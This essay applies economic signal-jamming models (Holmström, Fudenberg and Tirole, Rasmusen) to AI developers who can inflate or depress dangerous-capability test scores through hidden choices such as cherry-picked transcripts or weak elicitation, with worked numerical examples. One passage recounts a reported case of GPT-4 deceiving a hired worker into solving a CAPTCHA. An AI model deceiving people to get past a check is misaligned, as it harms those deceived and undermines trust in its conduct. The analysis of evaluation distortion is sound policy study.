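# Signal jamming and hidden actions in what AI developers reveal about danger

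## How a developer can influence the evidence about its own model

In economics, signal jamming means taking an action that others cannot see, or cannot separate from the truth, to change what they infer from the evidence. Bengt Holmström used the idea to explain why managers work hard while employers are still learning how able they are. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, who named it in the 1980s, used it to explain why an established firm might secretly reduce a new competitor's early profits. Economists do not seem to have published a signal-jamming model of the dangers of AI, so applying the idea there extends their work.

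The companies that build the most capable AI models also produce most of the evidence about how dangerous those models are. A regulator deciding whether a new model may go on sale, or a rival developer deciding how fast to release its own, does not have the model itself. They have only test scores, a list of precautions and some announcements, and the developer ran the tests, chose the precautions and timed the announcements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that large developers work with unreleased models weeks before the public does, and with early training data on future models months in advance. Their warnings therefore often concern progress that nobody outside can observe.

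The audience for this evidence is regulators, rivals, investors and the public. They want to know the danger level θ, the true but unknown degree of danger a model poses. Treating danger as a single number is a simplification, since a model can be very good at breaking into computers and no help to someone making a pathogen, but it lets us state exactly how evidence changes the audience's beliefs about it.

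### How an audience updates its belief

Before any test, the audience has a rough idea of θ. Suppose that idea takes the form of a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with its centre at m and a variance (a measure of spread) of v. This is the prior. The audience then sees one test score, x, which equals θ plus random noise. The noise also follows a bell curve, with its centre at zero and a variance of s. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence arrives, then yields a new bell curve called the posterior. Its centre is a weighted average of the prior and the score:

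new belief = (1 − λ) m + λ x, where λ = v / (v + s)

The weight on the evidence, λ, lies between 0 and 1. The formula can also be written as m + λ(x − m), so the audience moves its belief by a fraction λ of the surprise, x − m. It moves a long way if its prior is vague (large v) and hardly at all if it distrusts the precision of the test (large s).

Suppose the regulator initially estimates the model's danger at 40 on some index, with a standard deviation of 10, so v is 100. The test's noise has a standard deviation of 5, so s is 25 and λ is 100/125, or 0.8. A score of 60 moves the regulator's estimate from 40 to 56. If the noise had a standard deviation of 20, λ would fall to 0.2 and the same score would move the estimate only to 44.

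Now let the developer push the score by an amount a that nobody outside can see, so that x equals θ plus a plus noise. Picking the most alarming transcript out of hundreds makes a positive. Skimping on elicitation (the effort, tools and number of attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full ability) makes it negative. An audience that knows the developer is biased will not take the score at face value. It forms an expected distortion, a* , and subtracts it:

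new belief = m + λ(x − a* − m)

A regulator who expects a push of 5 treats the 60 as a 55 and ends with a belief of 52. This correction is right on average if the developer did push by 5. If the developer pushed by 10, the regulator's belief is too high by λ(a − a*), which here is 4 points.

That last case is not an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each party's behaviour is best given what it believes about the others, and those beliefs are right. The developer must have no better choice than a, given the correction it faces, and the audience must expect exactly that a. An equilibrium can therefore contain a real distortion, even one that takes substantial resources to produce, that misleads nobody on average. Holmström's model explains why someone would still produce it.

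### Cheap talk, signalling, disclosure and signal jamming

Cheap talk is a message that its sender loses nothing by sending. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced the classic model in 1982. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on how AI systems report their own uncertainty, summarises the result: the more the aims of an informed sender and an uninformed receiver differ, the less information the messages carry, until they carry none. A company's bare statement that its model frightens it is close to cheap talk. In June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for international coordination in the same fortnight in which they filed to sell shares, and on the less charitable reading in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, they lost nothing by doing so. That reading is slightly too strong, because warnings can bring political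 attacks. In October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to attack his "panic-inducing commentary", as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. A warning that brings a hostile letter from a senator shortly before a share sale does the company some harm, and so it can carry some information.

A signal is a visible, costly act by someone with private knowledge. It is informative when it costs some senders more than others. A developer that privately thinks its model is dangerous gives up less by delaying the release than one that thinks its model is safe, so a delay is some evidence that the developer sees danger. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. A sender can tie its hands with public commitments, sink money at the start (into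 test facilities, for instance), accept costs that fall due later, such as continuing verification, or pay up front for something whose cost its later conduct can offset. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the same four in game-theoretic models of a state ahead in AI that tries to convince another state it would not exploit a decisive advantage. But a developer can later weaken a public commitment. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy so that its promise to delay dangerous models holds only while it believes it has a significant lead.

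Disclosure concerns facts that the audience can verify once it sees them. The sender's only choice is whether to show them, so the audience can learn something from silence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example with an attacker and a defender who may be strong or weak. An AI system knows which and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the system has a strong reason to disclose this, because doing so keeps the attacker away. An attacker who hears nothing can therefore conclude that the defender is weak, and chooses a major attack. On average, the defender is worse off than with no AI system. A regulator could reason the same way about a developer that publishes its hacking results but leaves out its biology results, if the regulator knows that the developer ran the biology tests.

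Signal jamming happens before there is anything to disclose. The developer takes a hidden action that changes the score itself, and may then report the score truthfully. It needs no private knowledge of θ to do this, because even a developer as unsure of the danger as everyone else knows that fewer attempts at a hard task will tend to produce a lower score. Signalling, by contrast, depends on what the sender knows. The audience can't see the action, so it can respond only to what it expects the developer to have done.

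One episode can combine a hidden action with a failure of disclosure. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (the document a developer publishes on a model's training, failures and safety) described how the model deceived a hired worker into solving a CAPTCHA for it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions that humans had supplied. The prompting was a hidden action, and leaving it out was a failure of disclosure. A reader who did not know about the human help would credit the model with all of the cunning, just as a positive *a* raises a test score. The article suggests the motive may have been advertising, but someone condensing a long test into a short anecdote might have cut the same details without that motive.

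### Reasons to look more dangerous

The simplest motive for emphasising a model's danger is that a dangerous model seems powerful, and a powerful model is easier to sell. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. He reasons that investors have put enormous sums into AI companies, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation, which would surely also be able to handle routine tasks such as answering emails. He adds that the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and observes that technology leaders have lately shifted from warning about extinction to warning about job losses.

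Amodei has answered the part about jobs in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he writes that he warns of displacement so that policymakers and companies have the best chance to adapt, and denies trying to be a "prophet of doom". This is cheap talk, as any such denial would be.

Another motive is to hold back rivals. If a developer can persuade a government that advanced models are very dangerous, the government may impose rules that only rich companies can meet. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of this and calls it regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the company to makers of new drugs designing an approval process so onerous that no generic drug could get through. In Kahn's account, Amodei replies that Anthropic tries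 hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. The exemptions are on the public record, so they count for more than the denial about jobs, but they answer only part of the charge. The rules still apply to a competitor just above the threshold and to a company that wants to give away a model of the most advanced kind.

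Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the American cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. The executives decided to answer the evidence against their product by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies do something radically different, and flood the debate with possible future risks.

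In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that all these stories are plainly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or higher. He also shows that Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Finally, he lists people who were willing to give up money to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who had seen OpenAI from the inside. When Kokotajlo left in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which was a costly signal in the strict sense because it could have lost him $2 million in shares.

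Alexander's evidence is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that the scores are undistorted. The survey and the 2013 debate concern AI in general, whereas a regulator has to judge one model. Sincerity is also compatible with a positive a, because someone who believes the public is ignoring the danger has a reason to choose the most frightening transcript.

### Reasons to look safer

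The opposite temptation, to make a model look safe, is more ordinary and exists in most industries. A model that looks safe reaches customers sooner, attracts fewer restrictions and leaves its maker less exposed if someone sues. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that if its models develop too fast for its safety measures, the result could be more safety incidents, "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, highlights the company's further admission that its success depends largely on building the best models, which could conflict with its safety practices.

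Moreno's letter creates similar pressure. He asked how Amodei could invite Americans to invest their savings in a product that, by Amodei's own account, might lead to their extinction. Stan notes that Moreno wanted Amodei to emphasize national security instead. A chief executive who wanted to avoid controversy before a share sale would comply.

Competition adds to the pressure. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives". In a September 2026 interview, Amodei called for a slowdown and said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports.

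Anthropic's share filing doesn't clearly show whether the company wants to exaggerate danger or play it down. By Ortutay's count, 93 of its 335 pages cover risk factors, including the possibility of catastrophe for humanity. That length could reflect hype or legal caution. A company selling shares has to disclose its risks, and shareholders may sue over a danger it left out, so its lawyers would want a long list even if its executives would rather look safe. The same company can have reason to stress a danger to investors and play it down to a regulator.

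### A developer that only wants to be accurate

Some developers may only want the audience to estimate θ accurately. Amodei has explicitly claimed this aim. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, he wrote that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". His stated reason for wanting a slowdown is consistent with this aim. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he said that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, spent on making them reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

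Amodei's proposal on testing is more telling than either statement because it would take some of the evidence out of his control. He wants the law to require outside testing of the largest models for four kinds of risk, including hacking and biological weapons, and to let the government block a release. A developer that meant to slant its own results would have little reason to ask for this, unless it expected the tests to hurt its rivals more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is not persuaded that good intentions should count for much. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

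Accuracy is also hard to convey. If the developer did nothing to the earlier score of 60, the right belief is 56. A regulator who has read Sacks expects a push of 5 towards danger, subtracts it from the score and ends at a belief of 52. A colleague who has read Tegmark expects a push of 5 towards safety, adds it back and ends at 60. Both have misread an honest result, and the developer cannot correct either of them by saying it left the score alone, because a dishonest developer would say the same.

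## Theory: Holmström's career-concerns model

The two regulators who misread the honest score of 60 were guessing how far the developer had pushed it. Holmström's model replaces the guess with a calculation based on the benefits and drawbacks of pushing for the person who does it. The model was originally about a labour market. In 1980 the economist Eugene Fama had argued that managers need no bonuses to make them work, because a manager who performs badly will earn less later. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, formalised that argument and found that it holds only under narrow assumptions. The paper first appeared in 1982, in a volume that was hard to find, according to *Assessing Managerial Ability* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2017), a survey of how firms judge their executives.

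### Why the manager works hard and fools nobody

In the model, what a manager produces in a period is

y = talent + effort + noise

Employers see the manager's output but not her effort. Nobody knows her talent, not even the manager herself, and everyone starts with the same normal prior about it. Employers pay each period's wage in advance, and no contract ties it to output. But they compete for the manager, so her wage equals the output they expect from her. A good year therefore raises next year's wage if employers read it as a sign of talent.

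The simplest version has two periods. Acemoglu (2024), in *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, an MIT lecture, solves it backward from the second period. In that period the manager has no future employer to impress, so she makes no effort, and her wage equals her expected talent. Employers estimate that talent from first-period output. They know that some of the output came from effort, so they subtract the amount they expect, a*, and move their estimate by λ for each unit by which the remainder differs from their earlier estimate.

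Now take the manager's side. She cannot change a* by working more or less, because employers don't see her work. One more unit of effort raises output by one unit, which raises their estimate by λ, and next period's wage by λ too. Because that money arrives later, she values it at βλ, where β is a discount factor below 1. She keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost her exactly that much:

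marginal cost of effort = βλ

The employers' expectation a* does not appear in this condition, so her best effort is the same whatever they expect. Employers can solve the equation too, so in equilibrium they correctly expect that effort. If β is 0.9, λ is 0.5 and effort of a costs her a²/2, the marginal cost is a, and a* is 0.45. An extra unit of effort produces output worth 1, so the efficient amount would be 1. Acemoglu attributes the shortfall to the delay in her reward and to employers crediting only part of any good result to talent.

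In equilibrium employers subtract exactly the effort the manager made, so it doesn't bias their estimate of her talent. Holmström concludes that she "cannot fool the market", yet is trapped into supplying the effort that employers expect. If she stopped working, output would fall by 0.45, employers would still subtract 0.45, and they would underestimate her talent by 0.225. Hermalin and Weisbach call this behaviour signal jamming and compare the manager to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

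### How effort changes over time

If talent never changes, employers learn less from each year's output than from the last. When the prior and the noise have equal variances, the weight on each new observation falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, and so on towards zero. Effort falls too, because it has less and less effect on employers' opinion of the worker. In a career of fixed length, effort also falls because fewer paydays remain.

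Early in a career, the pressure to work hard can be excessive. Hermalin and Weisbach work through an example with ten periods, a discount factor of 0.9 and equal variances. In the first period, an extra unit of effort adds about 1.35 to the present value of the manager's future wages, although the output it produces is worth only 1. She therefore works too hard when young and makes little effort at the end of her career. Acemoglu illustrates this pattern by comparing assistant professors with tenured ones.

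The decline stops short of zero if talent keeps changing. Holmström lets talent take a small random step each period, so old evidence becomes less informative. The weight on the newest observation then settles at some positive λ, and effort settles where its marginal cost equals βλ / (1 − β(1 − λ)). With β at 0.9 and λ at 0.5, that marginal cost is 0.82, well above the 0.45 of the two-period case, because each good result now raises many later wages. It reaches the efficient level of 1 only if the manager doesn't discount the future at all, which is the case where Fama was right.

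More accurate measurement of output also raises effort. When there is little noise, employers attribute a surprisingly good year to talent rather than luck, so a manager gains more by producing one.

*Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) identifies several mistakes in Holmström's mathematics. One formula for effort started its sum a period too early, as though effort could raise a wage that employers had already paid, and another contained one factor too many. Holmström had also assumed too little about the cost of effort. If the first few units of effort have no cost, effort never falls to zero, since the manager has no reason to withhold them. Without discounting, her total utility can be infinite, so her best choice is undefined unless one simply takes the equation's solution as the answer. Heinsalu repairs the proofs and reports that the results "remain qualitatively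 the same".

Hermalin and Weisbach consider it impossible to test the model directly on real careers, because nobody can measure effort. Researchers have instead checked secondary predictions, such as whether salaries depend on past performance. In laboratory experiments, however, the experimenter can observe the hidden action.

### A developer in the manager's place

Putting an AI developer where the manager stood is a new application of the model, and the numbers here are invented. The danger level θ replaces talent, and the hidden distortion a replaces effort:

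y = θ + a + ε

Here y is the test score and ε is the noise. The developer gains v for every point by which its audience raises its estimate of the danger. (From here on, v means this gain, not the variance of the prior as in the earlier formula for λ.) The algebra is the same whether the motive for looking dangerous is commercial or sincere. A distortion of size a lowers the developer's payoff by ca²/2, so each further point of exaggeration is harder to produce or hide than the one before.

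An extra point of distortion moves the audience's belief by λ and so earns vλ. It costs ca. The developer stops where the two are equal:

a* = vλ / c

Suppose the prior mean is 50 and both variances are 100, so λ is 0.5. Each point of perceived danger is worth $8 million to the developer (v = 8), and c is 1, so a* is 4. If the undistorted test would have given 60, the developer adds 4 and the audience sees 64. An audience that took this score at face value would raise its estimate to 57. An audience that knows the model subtracts 4 and raises its estimate to 55, the same estimate it would have reached from an undistorted 60.

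The developer has spent 4²/2, or $8 million, on an exaggeration that the audience fully discounts. But if it had not exaggerated, it would have shown 60, and the audience, still subtracting 4, would have read that as 56 and ended at 53. Those two lost points are worth $16 million, so the developer is $8 million better off exaggerating. It would do better still if it could prove that it had not exaggerated, because it would then get the 55 without spending anything.

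So in the basic model, distortion doesn't make the audience's estimate any less accurate. The remaining variance is 50 with or without it. The harm is the wasted effort and the penalty on candour, which is λa*, or 2 points here. Combing through transcripts for the most alarming one produces only alarm, so more of the effort is wasted than in Holmström's firm, where the manager's hidden effort at least produces something that somebody wants.

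The penalty also affects a developer that only wants its audience to hold the right belief. If the regulator expects a push of 4, that developer has to exaggerate by 4 to bring the regulator's belief to 55. Someone who later discovered the exaggeration would find it hard to tell whether the developer had acted out of greed.

Under Holmström's dynamics, a company's incentive to distort should fade for an old AI model that outsiders have studied for years. A new model brings fresh uncertainty about θ, so a company that releases one every few months keeps both λ and its incentive to distort high.

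### Better tests can bring more distortion

Since a* rises with λ, a more precise test gives the developer a stronger reason to distort it. Precise tests may still be a good idea, but how more information affects effort depends on the kind of information. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) compares two kinds. News about the noise, such as learning that an exam was unusually hard, makes output a better guide to the manager's talent and raises her effort. A separate indication of talent that she cannot influence makes the audience rely less on her output and lowers her effort.

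In the running example, a regulator could halve the noise variance of the developer's test from 100 to 50. Or it could leave that test unchanged and add an independent test that the developer cannot influence, with a noise variance of 100.

| | Weight on the developer's score (λ) | Expected distortion (a*) | Penalty on candour | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.50 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 50 |
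| Same test, half the noise variance | 0.67 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 33 |
| Original test plus an independent one | 0.33 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 33 |

Both improvements leave the regulator equally well informed. The first increases the distortion by a third, and the second cuts it by a third. The independent test reduces the distortion before anyone sees its result, as long as the developer knows the test is coming.

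A coarser report also changes the incentive. Dewatripont and colleagues describe a university that tells employers only whether a student passed. If most students are near the pass mark, this can make them work harder than full grades would, because a small effort puts a weak student in the same group as the best. If talent and noise follow a bell curve, full grades give the stronger incentive. If the developer's audience learned only whether the score had crossed a danger threshold, set at the score the audience expected, the distortion would fall from 4 to about 2.5, but the audience would also learn less about θ.

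When an audience sees several scores, the developer has the most reason to distort the ones the audience trusts. In *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design*, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2004) model a worker with two tasks. They find that noise in the measure of one task makes employers rely more on the other measures, which weakens the worker's career incentive on that task. Likewise, if a regulator stopped trusting a biology test and relied on the hacking test instead, the developer would have more reason to distort the hacking results.

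All these calculations assume an audience that weighs evidence by Bayes' rule. Hermalin and Weisbach cite psychological research in which people put too much weight on new evidence and too little on what they already knew. If a regulator revised its estimate by 0.8 of each surprise, when 0.5 was correct, the developer's best distortion would rise from 4 to 6.4.

### A developer that wants to look safe

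For a developer that loses by looking dangerous, v is negative and the rest of the algebra is unchanged. With v at −8, a* is −4. The developer shows 56 where an undistorted test would have given 60, the audience adds 4 back, and its belief is again 55. Honesty now hurts the developer by making it look too dangerous. If it shows an honest 60, the audience assumes that an undistorted test would have given 64, and its belief rises to 57, two points higher than it should be.

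Dewatripont and colleagues give an example close to this case. A worker operates a machine that wears out with use, and employers judge the worker's talent by the machine's condition. The worker would happily do a certain amount of work, but does less so that the machine stays in good shape and employers attribute its condition to talent.

Testing an AI model can work the same way. Elicitation is useful but tends to uncover danger, so a developer that wants to look safe has a reason to do less of it. The harm is that useful work goes undone, whereas exaggeration wastes money on manufacturing alarm. The cost c is whatever the developer loses by knowing less about its own product. A regulator who adds back the right 4 points has the right estimate of θ but still lacks the details of what the model can do, which it needs to choose safeguards.

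A team that runs few tests because it lacks staff and time also produces a score of 56. If the regulator correctly expects that shortage, it can add the same 4 points without deciding why the team ran few tests.

### When the developer knows more than its audience

In Holmström's model, the manager learns about her talent at the same time as everyone else. AI developers can study their systems before outsiders do, so they will often have a good idea of θ before the official test.

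Acemoglu notes that the same results apply when the manager knows her own ability. For a developer that knows how dangerous its model is, θ still enters the score whatever the developer does, and an extra point of distortion still moves the audience's estimate by λ. A developer that knows its model's danger is 30 and one that knows it is 70 will therefore both distort the score by 4 points, and the audience can subtract 4 from either score.

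That conclusion depends on the push being equally easy and equally rewarding for both developers, which seems doubtful for AI. Alarming transcripts are presumably easier to find in a dangerous model than in a harmless one. If so, the developer of the dangerous model exaggerates more, and the size of the push becomes evidence about θ, much as a costly delay is. Jamming is then mixed with signalling, and the audience cannot recover the undistorted score by subtracting a single number.

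Developers may also differ in how much they want to influence the audience. *Ambition and Talent* adds a similar difference to the career model by letting managers vary in their taste for income as well as in ability. Employers expect ambitious managers to work harder and so pay them more, which gives every manager a reason to prove their ambition. But employers who see that ambition may then credit past output to hard work and lower their estimate of the manager's ability. Managers therefore probably work harder early in their careers and less hard later. Similarly, when a developer with a record of dramatic warnings issues another, a regulator may learn more about the developer's eagerness to warn than about its model. An audience that cannot tell whether a warning reflects eagerness or danger can no longer fully correct for the eagerness, and analysing that problem requires a different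 model.

Even without private knowledge, a developer might prefer not to run a test. In the second half of Holmström's paper, which is about investment, a project's outcome reveals the manager's talent. Before the outcome is known, the average of the beliefs people might later hold about her talent must equal their current belief. Investing therefore can't raise her expected reputation, but it does put her reputation at risk, so a risk-averse manager will say she found no project worth proposing, and the firm can't prove otherwise. A risk-averse developer could similarly report that no adequate test exists for some danger, and for certain dangers that may be true.

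### When effort multiplies talent

The basic model has one equilibrium because output depends on the sum of effort and talent, so a unit of effort raises output by the same amount for everyone, whatever employers expect. Dewatripont and colleagues point out that there can be more than one equilibrium if effort and talent reinforce each other, a case they treat in their companion paper, *The economics of career concerns, part II*. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's summary, employers' expectations of high effort and of low effort can both be self-fulfilling.

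Elicitation plausibly belongs to this second case. A model with no dangerous ability will show none however hard the testers try, and a very dangerous one will show little if they barely try. So suppose that the score is the danger level multiplied by the intensity of testing, plus noise:

y = aθ + ε

In this example, the prior mean stays at 50, both variances stay at 100, and c stays at 1. The developer gains 0.1 for each point of perceived danger.

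If the regulator expects an intensity of 2, it treats the score as twice the danger plus noise. By Bayes' rule, it moves its estimate by 0.4 for each point by which the score differs from what it expected. One more unit of intensity would raise the expected score by 50, the regulator's estimate by 20 and the developer's gain by 2. At an intensity of 2, the marginal cost is also 2. The developer therefore tests at the intensity the regulator expected, and the remaining variance of the regulator's estimate falls from 100 to 20.

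If the regulator instead expects no real testing, it treats the score as pure noise and ignores it. The developer then gains nothing by testing, so it does none, which again confirms the expectation. The variance stays at 100, so the regulator learns nothing. In the other case it learns a great deal, even though the developer, its motives and the available test are the same.

In this version, the hidden action affects how much the evidence reveals as well as which way it points. *Career concerns with exponential learning* (2017) studies a related case over time, in which effort helps a worker achieve a breakthrough only if the worker is skilled. How fast employers learn depends on how hard they think the worker has been trying, because a long wait for a breakthrough suggests low skill only if the worker was trying.

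A developer that wants to look safe cannot reach the better of these two equilibria. Harder testing raises its expected score, so it tests only as much as a rule or some other motive makes it test. For a developer that wants credit for a powerful model, the regulator's attitude can decide which equilibrium results. If the regulator dismisses all company testing as theatre, the developer loses its reason to test properly.

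## Theory: Fudenberg and Tirole's model of misleading a rival

Holmström's manager distorts evidence about herself, but a company can also distort what a rival learns about the rival's own prospects. Fudenberg and Tirole's *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (1986) uses this idea to explain predation, in which a firm gives up profit now to drive a rival out and earn more later.

Many economists once thought predation was irrational, a view that Bolton, Brodley and Riordan trace in *Predatory Pricing* to John McGee's 1958 article on Standard Oil. McGee argued that a large firm that cuts its price loses more than its small victim, because it sells much more at the low price, and that lenders would keep an efficient victim afloat. He took for granted that everyone knows how well the victim would do in normal times, whereas in Fudenberg and Tirole's model even the victim doesn't know this.

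### How the entrant corrects for a secret price cut

In the model, an entrant has just joined a market where an incumbent already operates. Both firms know everything relevant about the incumbent, but the entrant is unsure how profitable its own business will be. *Misinformative Advertising* (Ruiz-Aliseda, 2009) describes the unknown as the entrant's fixed cost of production. The entrant uses its first profits to decide whether to stay, and the incumbent can secretly lower those profits by cutting its own price.

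As an invented example, suppose the entrant's normal profit per period is equally likely to be anything from a $10 million loss to a $10 million gain. There are two periods. In the first, the incumbent can reduce the entrant's profit by b million dollars, which costs the incumbent b²/2 million dollars. If the entrant then leaves, the incumbent gains $60 million.

The incumbent has nobody left to mislead in the second period, so it charges its normal price. The entrant should therefore stay if its normal profit is above zero. It estimates that profit by adding the damage it expects the incumbent to have done to its first-period result. The incumbent can't change this expectation, but another $1 million of hidden damage would drive out an entrant whose normal profit is less than $1 million above break-even. The chance of meeting such an entrant is one in 20, so the extra damage is worth $3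 million on average. The incumbent stops when the next million of damage would also cost it $3 million, which happens when b is 3. The entrant can do the same calculation, so it expects b to be 3.

An entrant with a normal profit of $1 million will see a loss of $2 million, add back $3 million and stay. One with a normal loss of $1 million will see a loss of $4 million, add back $3 million and leave. Both decisions are correct, and the incumbent has spent $4.5 million without driving out anyone who would otherwise have stayed. But if it stopped cutting its price, the entrant would still add back $3 million, and an entrant with a normal loss of up to $3 million would wrongly stay. That would cost the incumbent $9 million on average.

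The price cut does affect the earlier decision to enter. Without it, the entrant would expect to break even in the first period and earn $2.5 million on average in the second, since it can leave if its prospects turn out to be bad. With it, the entrant expects to lose $3 million in the first period, more than it expects to earn in the second, so it stays out even if entry is free. The incumbent then never has to cut its price. Ruiz-Aliseda likewise summarizes the 1986 paper as showing that signal jamming leaves the incentive to exit unchanged but discourages entry.

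### Misleading a rival and garbling its evidence

The entrant could correct for the price cut because the cut always reduced its profit by the same known amount. Now suppose that in normal conditions a sound entrant earns $10 million and an unsound one loses $5 million, but that both lose $5 million if the incumbent cuts its price. After a price cut, the entrant can't work out from its results which kind it is.

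Suppose half of all entrants are sound, the price cut costs the incumbent $2 million, and an entrant's departure is worth $8 million to the incumbent. If entrants always took a loss as a sign that they were unsound, the incumbent would cut its price, because driving out the sound half is worth an average of $4 million per entrant. If entrants assumed that the incumbent always cut its price, the cut would be pointless, because the average entrant earns $2.5 million in normal conditions and so would ignore its losses and stay.

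In the only equilibrium, both firms act unpredictably. The incumbent cuts its price half the time, and an entrant that has lost money leaves half the time, so a quarter of sound entrants leave and half of unsound ones stay. Neither kind would make a mistake if the incumbent never interfered. In the experiment *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games*, entrants also stayed out by mistake when the incumbent had not interfered.

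If only 30% of entrants were sound, the incumbent would always cut its price, and every entrant would lose money, learn nothing and leave. At 20%, there would be too few sound entrants to justify the price cut, and entrants could trust their results again.

The two examples show the difference between misleading and garbling. Misleading shifts the evidence in one direction, and an audience that knows the size of the shift can correct for it. Garbling makes different truths produce the same evidence, so the audience can't recover the truth even if it knows exactly what the other side did.

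Bolton and colleagues draw a related distinction between misleading a rival, which requires secrecy, and garbling its evidence, which can be done openly. When a company tries out a product in a test market, as one coffee company did when it entered the eastern United States, an established seller can offer secret discounts so that the newcomer concludes that few people want its product. If the seller cuts its price openly instead, the newcomer knows why its sales are poor but still can't find out how the product would sell at normal prices.

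### When the incumbent has something to reveal

In 1982 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a model of limit pricing, which means charging a low price to keep competitors from entering. In their model the entrant can see the incumbent's price but not its costs. It would enter against a high-cost incumbent and stay away from a low-cost one. A low-cost incumbent can show that its costs are low by charging so little that a high-cost firm would lose more by copying the price than it would gain by keeping the market to itself. The entrant then learns the truth and makes the same decision it would have made with full information. Meanwhile, customers benefit from the lower price.

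The other possibility is pooling, in which both types of incumbent charge the same price and the entrant learns nothing. This can happen only if the entrant would stay out based on its initial beliefs. The high-cost incumbent then copies the price a low-cost one would charge anyway, and there is less entry than if costs were public.

Joseph Harrington showed that if the incumbent's costs also indicate what the entrant's would be, the incumbent instead wants to appear to have high costs. It therefore charges more than it otherwise would, so that the entrant worries its own costs would be high too.

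*Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing* (Rasmusen, 1997) combines jamming and signalling in one model. The incumbent knows whether the market is large enough for two firms, but a potential rival sees only the incumbent's first-period profits. The incumbent can choose high or moderate revenue in a large market and moderate or low revenue in a small one, so a moderate result could come from either.

Suppose that low, moderate and high revenue are 6, 8 and 12 for each firm when two share the market, and that each firm has costs of 10. A firm alone in the market earns M times as much revenue, where M is 2. If an incumbent in a large market shows high revenue, it makes a profit of 14 in the first period, but then has to share the market and makes 2 in the second, for a total of 16. If it holds its revenue down to the moderate level and the rival stays away, it makes 6 and then 14, for a total of 20.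 Whether the rival stays away depends on how likely it initially thought a small market was.

| Monopoly premium (M) | Small market more likely | Large market more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | The incumbent hides nothing | The incumbent hides nothing |
| 1.5 to 2.4 | An incumbent in a large market always hides its size, and the rival stays out | An incumbent in a large market sometimes hides its size, and a rival that sees moderate revenue sometimes enters |
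| Above 2.4 | An incumbent in a large market always hides its size, and the rival stays out | An incumbent in a small market cuts its revenue to the low level to prove that the market is small |

When the incumbent always hides a large market, jamming and pooling are the same thing, since the rival learns nothing from moderate revenue. Signalling replaces jamming when a monopoly is very valuable and the rival has good reason to doubt that moderate revenue means a small market. An incumbent whose market is small then has to sacrifice revenue to be believed. Rasmusen says that the incumbent is, in effect, signalling that it isn't jamming. Low revenue is convincing only because a large market cannot produce it, an assumption Rasmusen calls important.

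Rasmusen also finds that the possibility of such strategies can encourage firms to open new markets or discourage them from doing so. A pioneer that can conceal its success has more to gain from looking for a new market.

### What a leading AI developer could distort

Applying these models to AI developers is new. Suppose a smaller developer, the follower, is deciding whether to pursue a line of research, such as a new way of training models to work for days without supervision. It has its own trial results and can partly observe how the same approach went for a leading developer, including the test scores and hazards the leader reported and what the work seemed to cost.

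The leader can't affect most of the follower's own trials, such as when the follower trains a small model and tests it on its own computers. Fudenberg and Tirole's entrant is easier to mislead because it learns from its profits in a market where the incumbent also sets a price. The follower is in that position only once it starts selling. If the leader secretly gives large customers a discount, the follower's first product may sell badly, and the follower may conclude that nobody wants it. The leader could also make the research look expensive by quietly reserving scarce chips, but the research really would be more expensive for as long as the leader kept reserving them.

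The leader has much more control over what the follower sees of the leader's own work. It can choose which results to publish, how hard to look for hazards, and whether to disclose a success. It loses much of this control once its model is on sale, because the follower can buy access and run its own tests. It has even less control over what the follower sees of a public accident. The best opportunity for jamming therefore comes between the leader's first results and the model's release.

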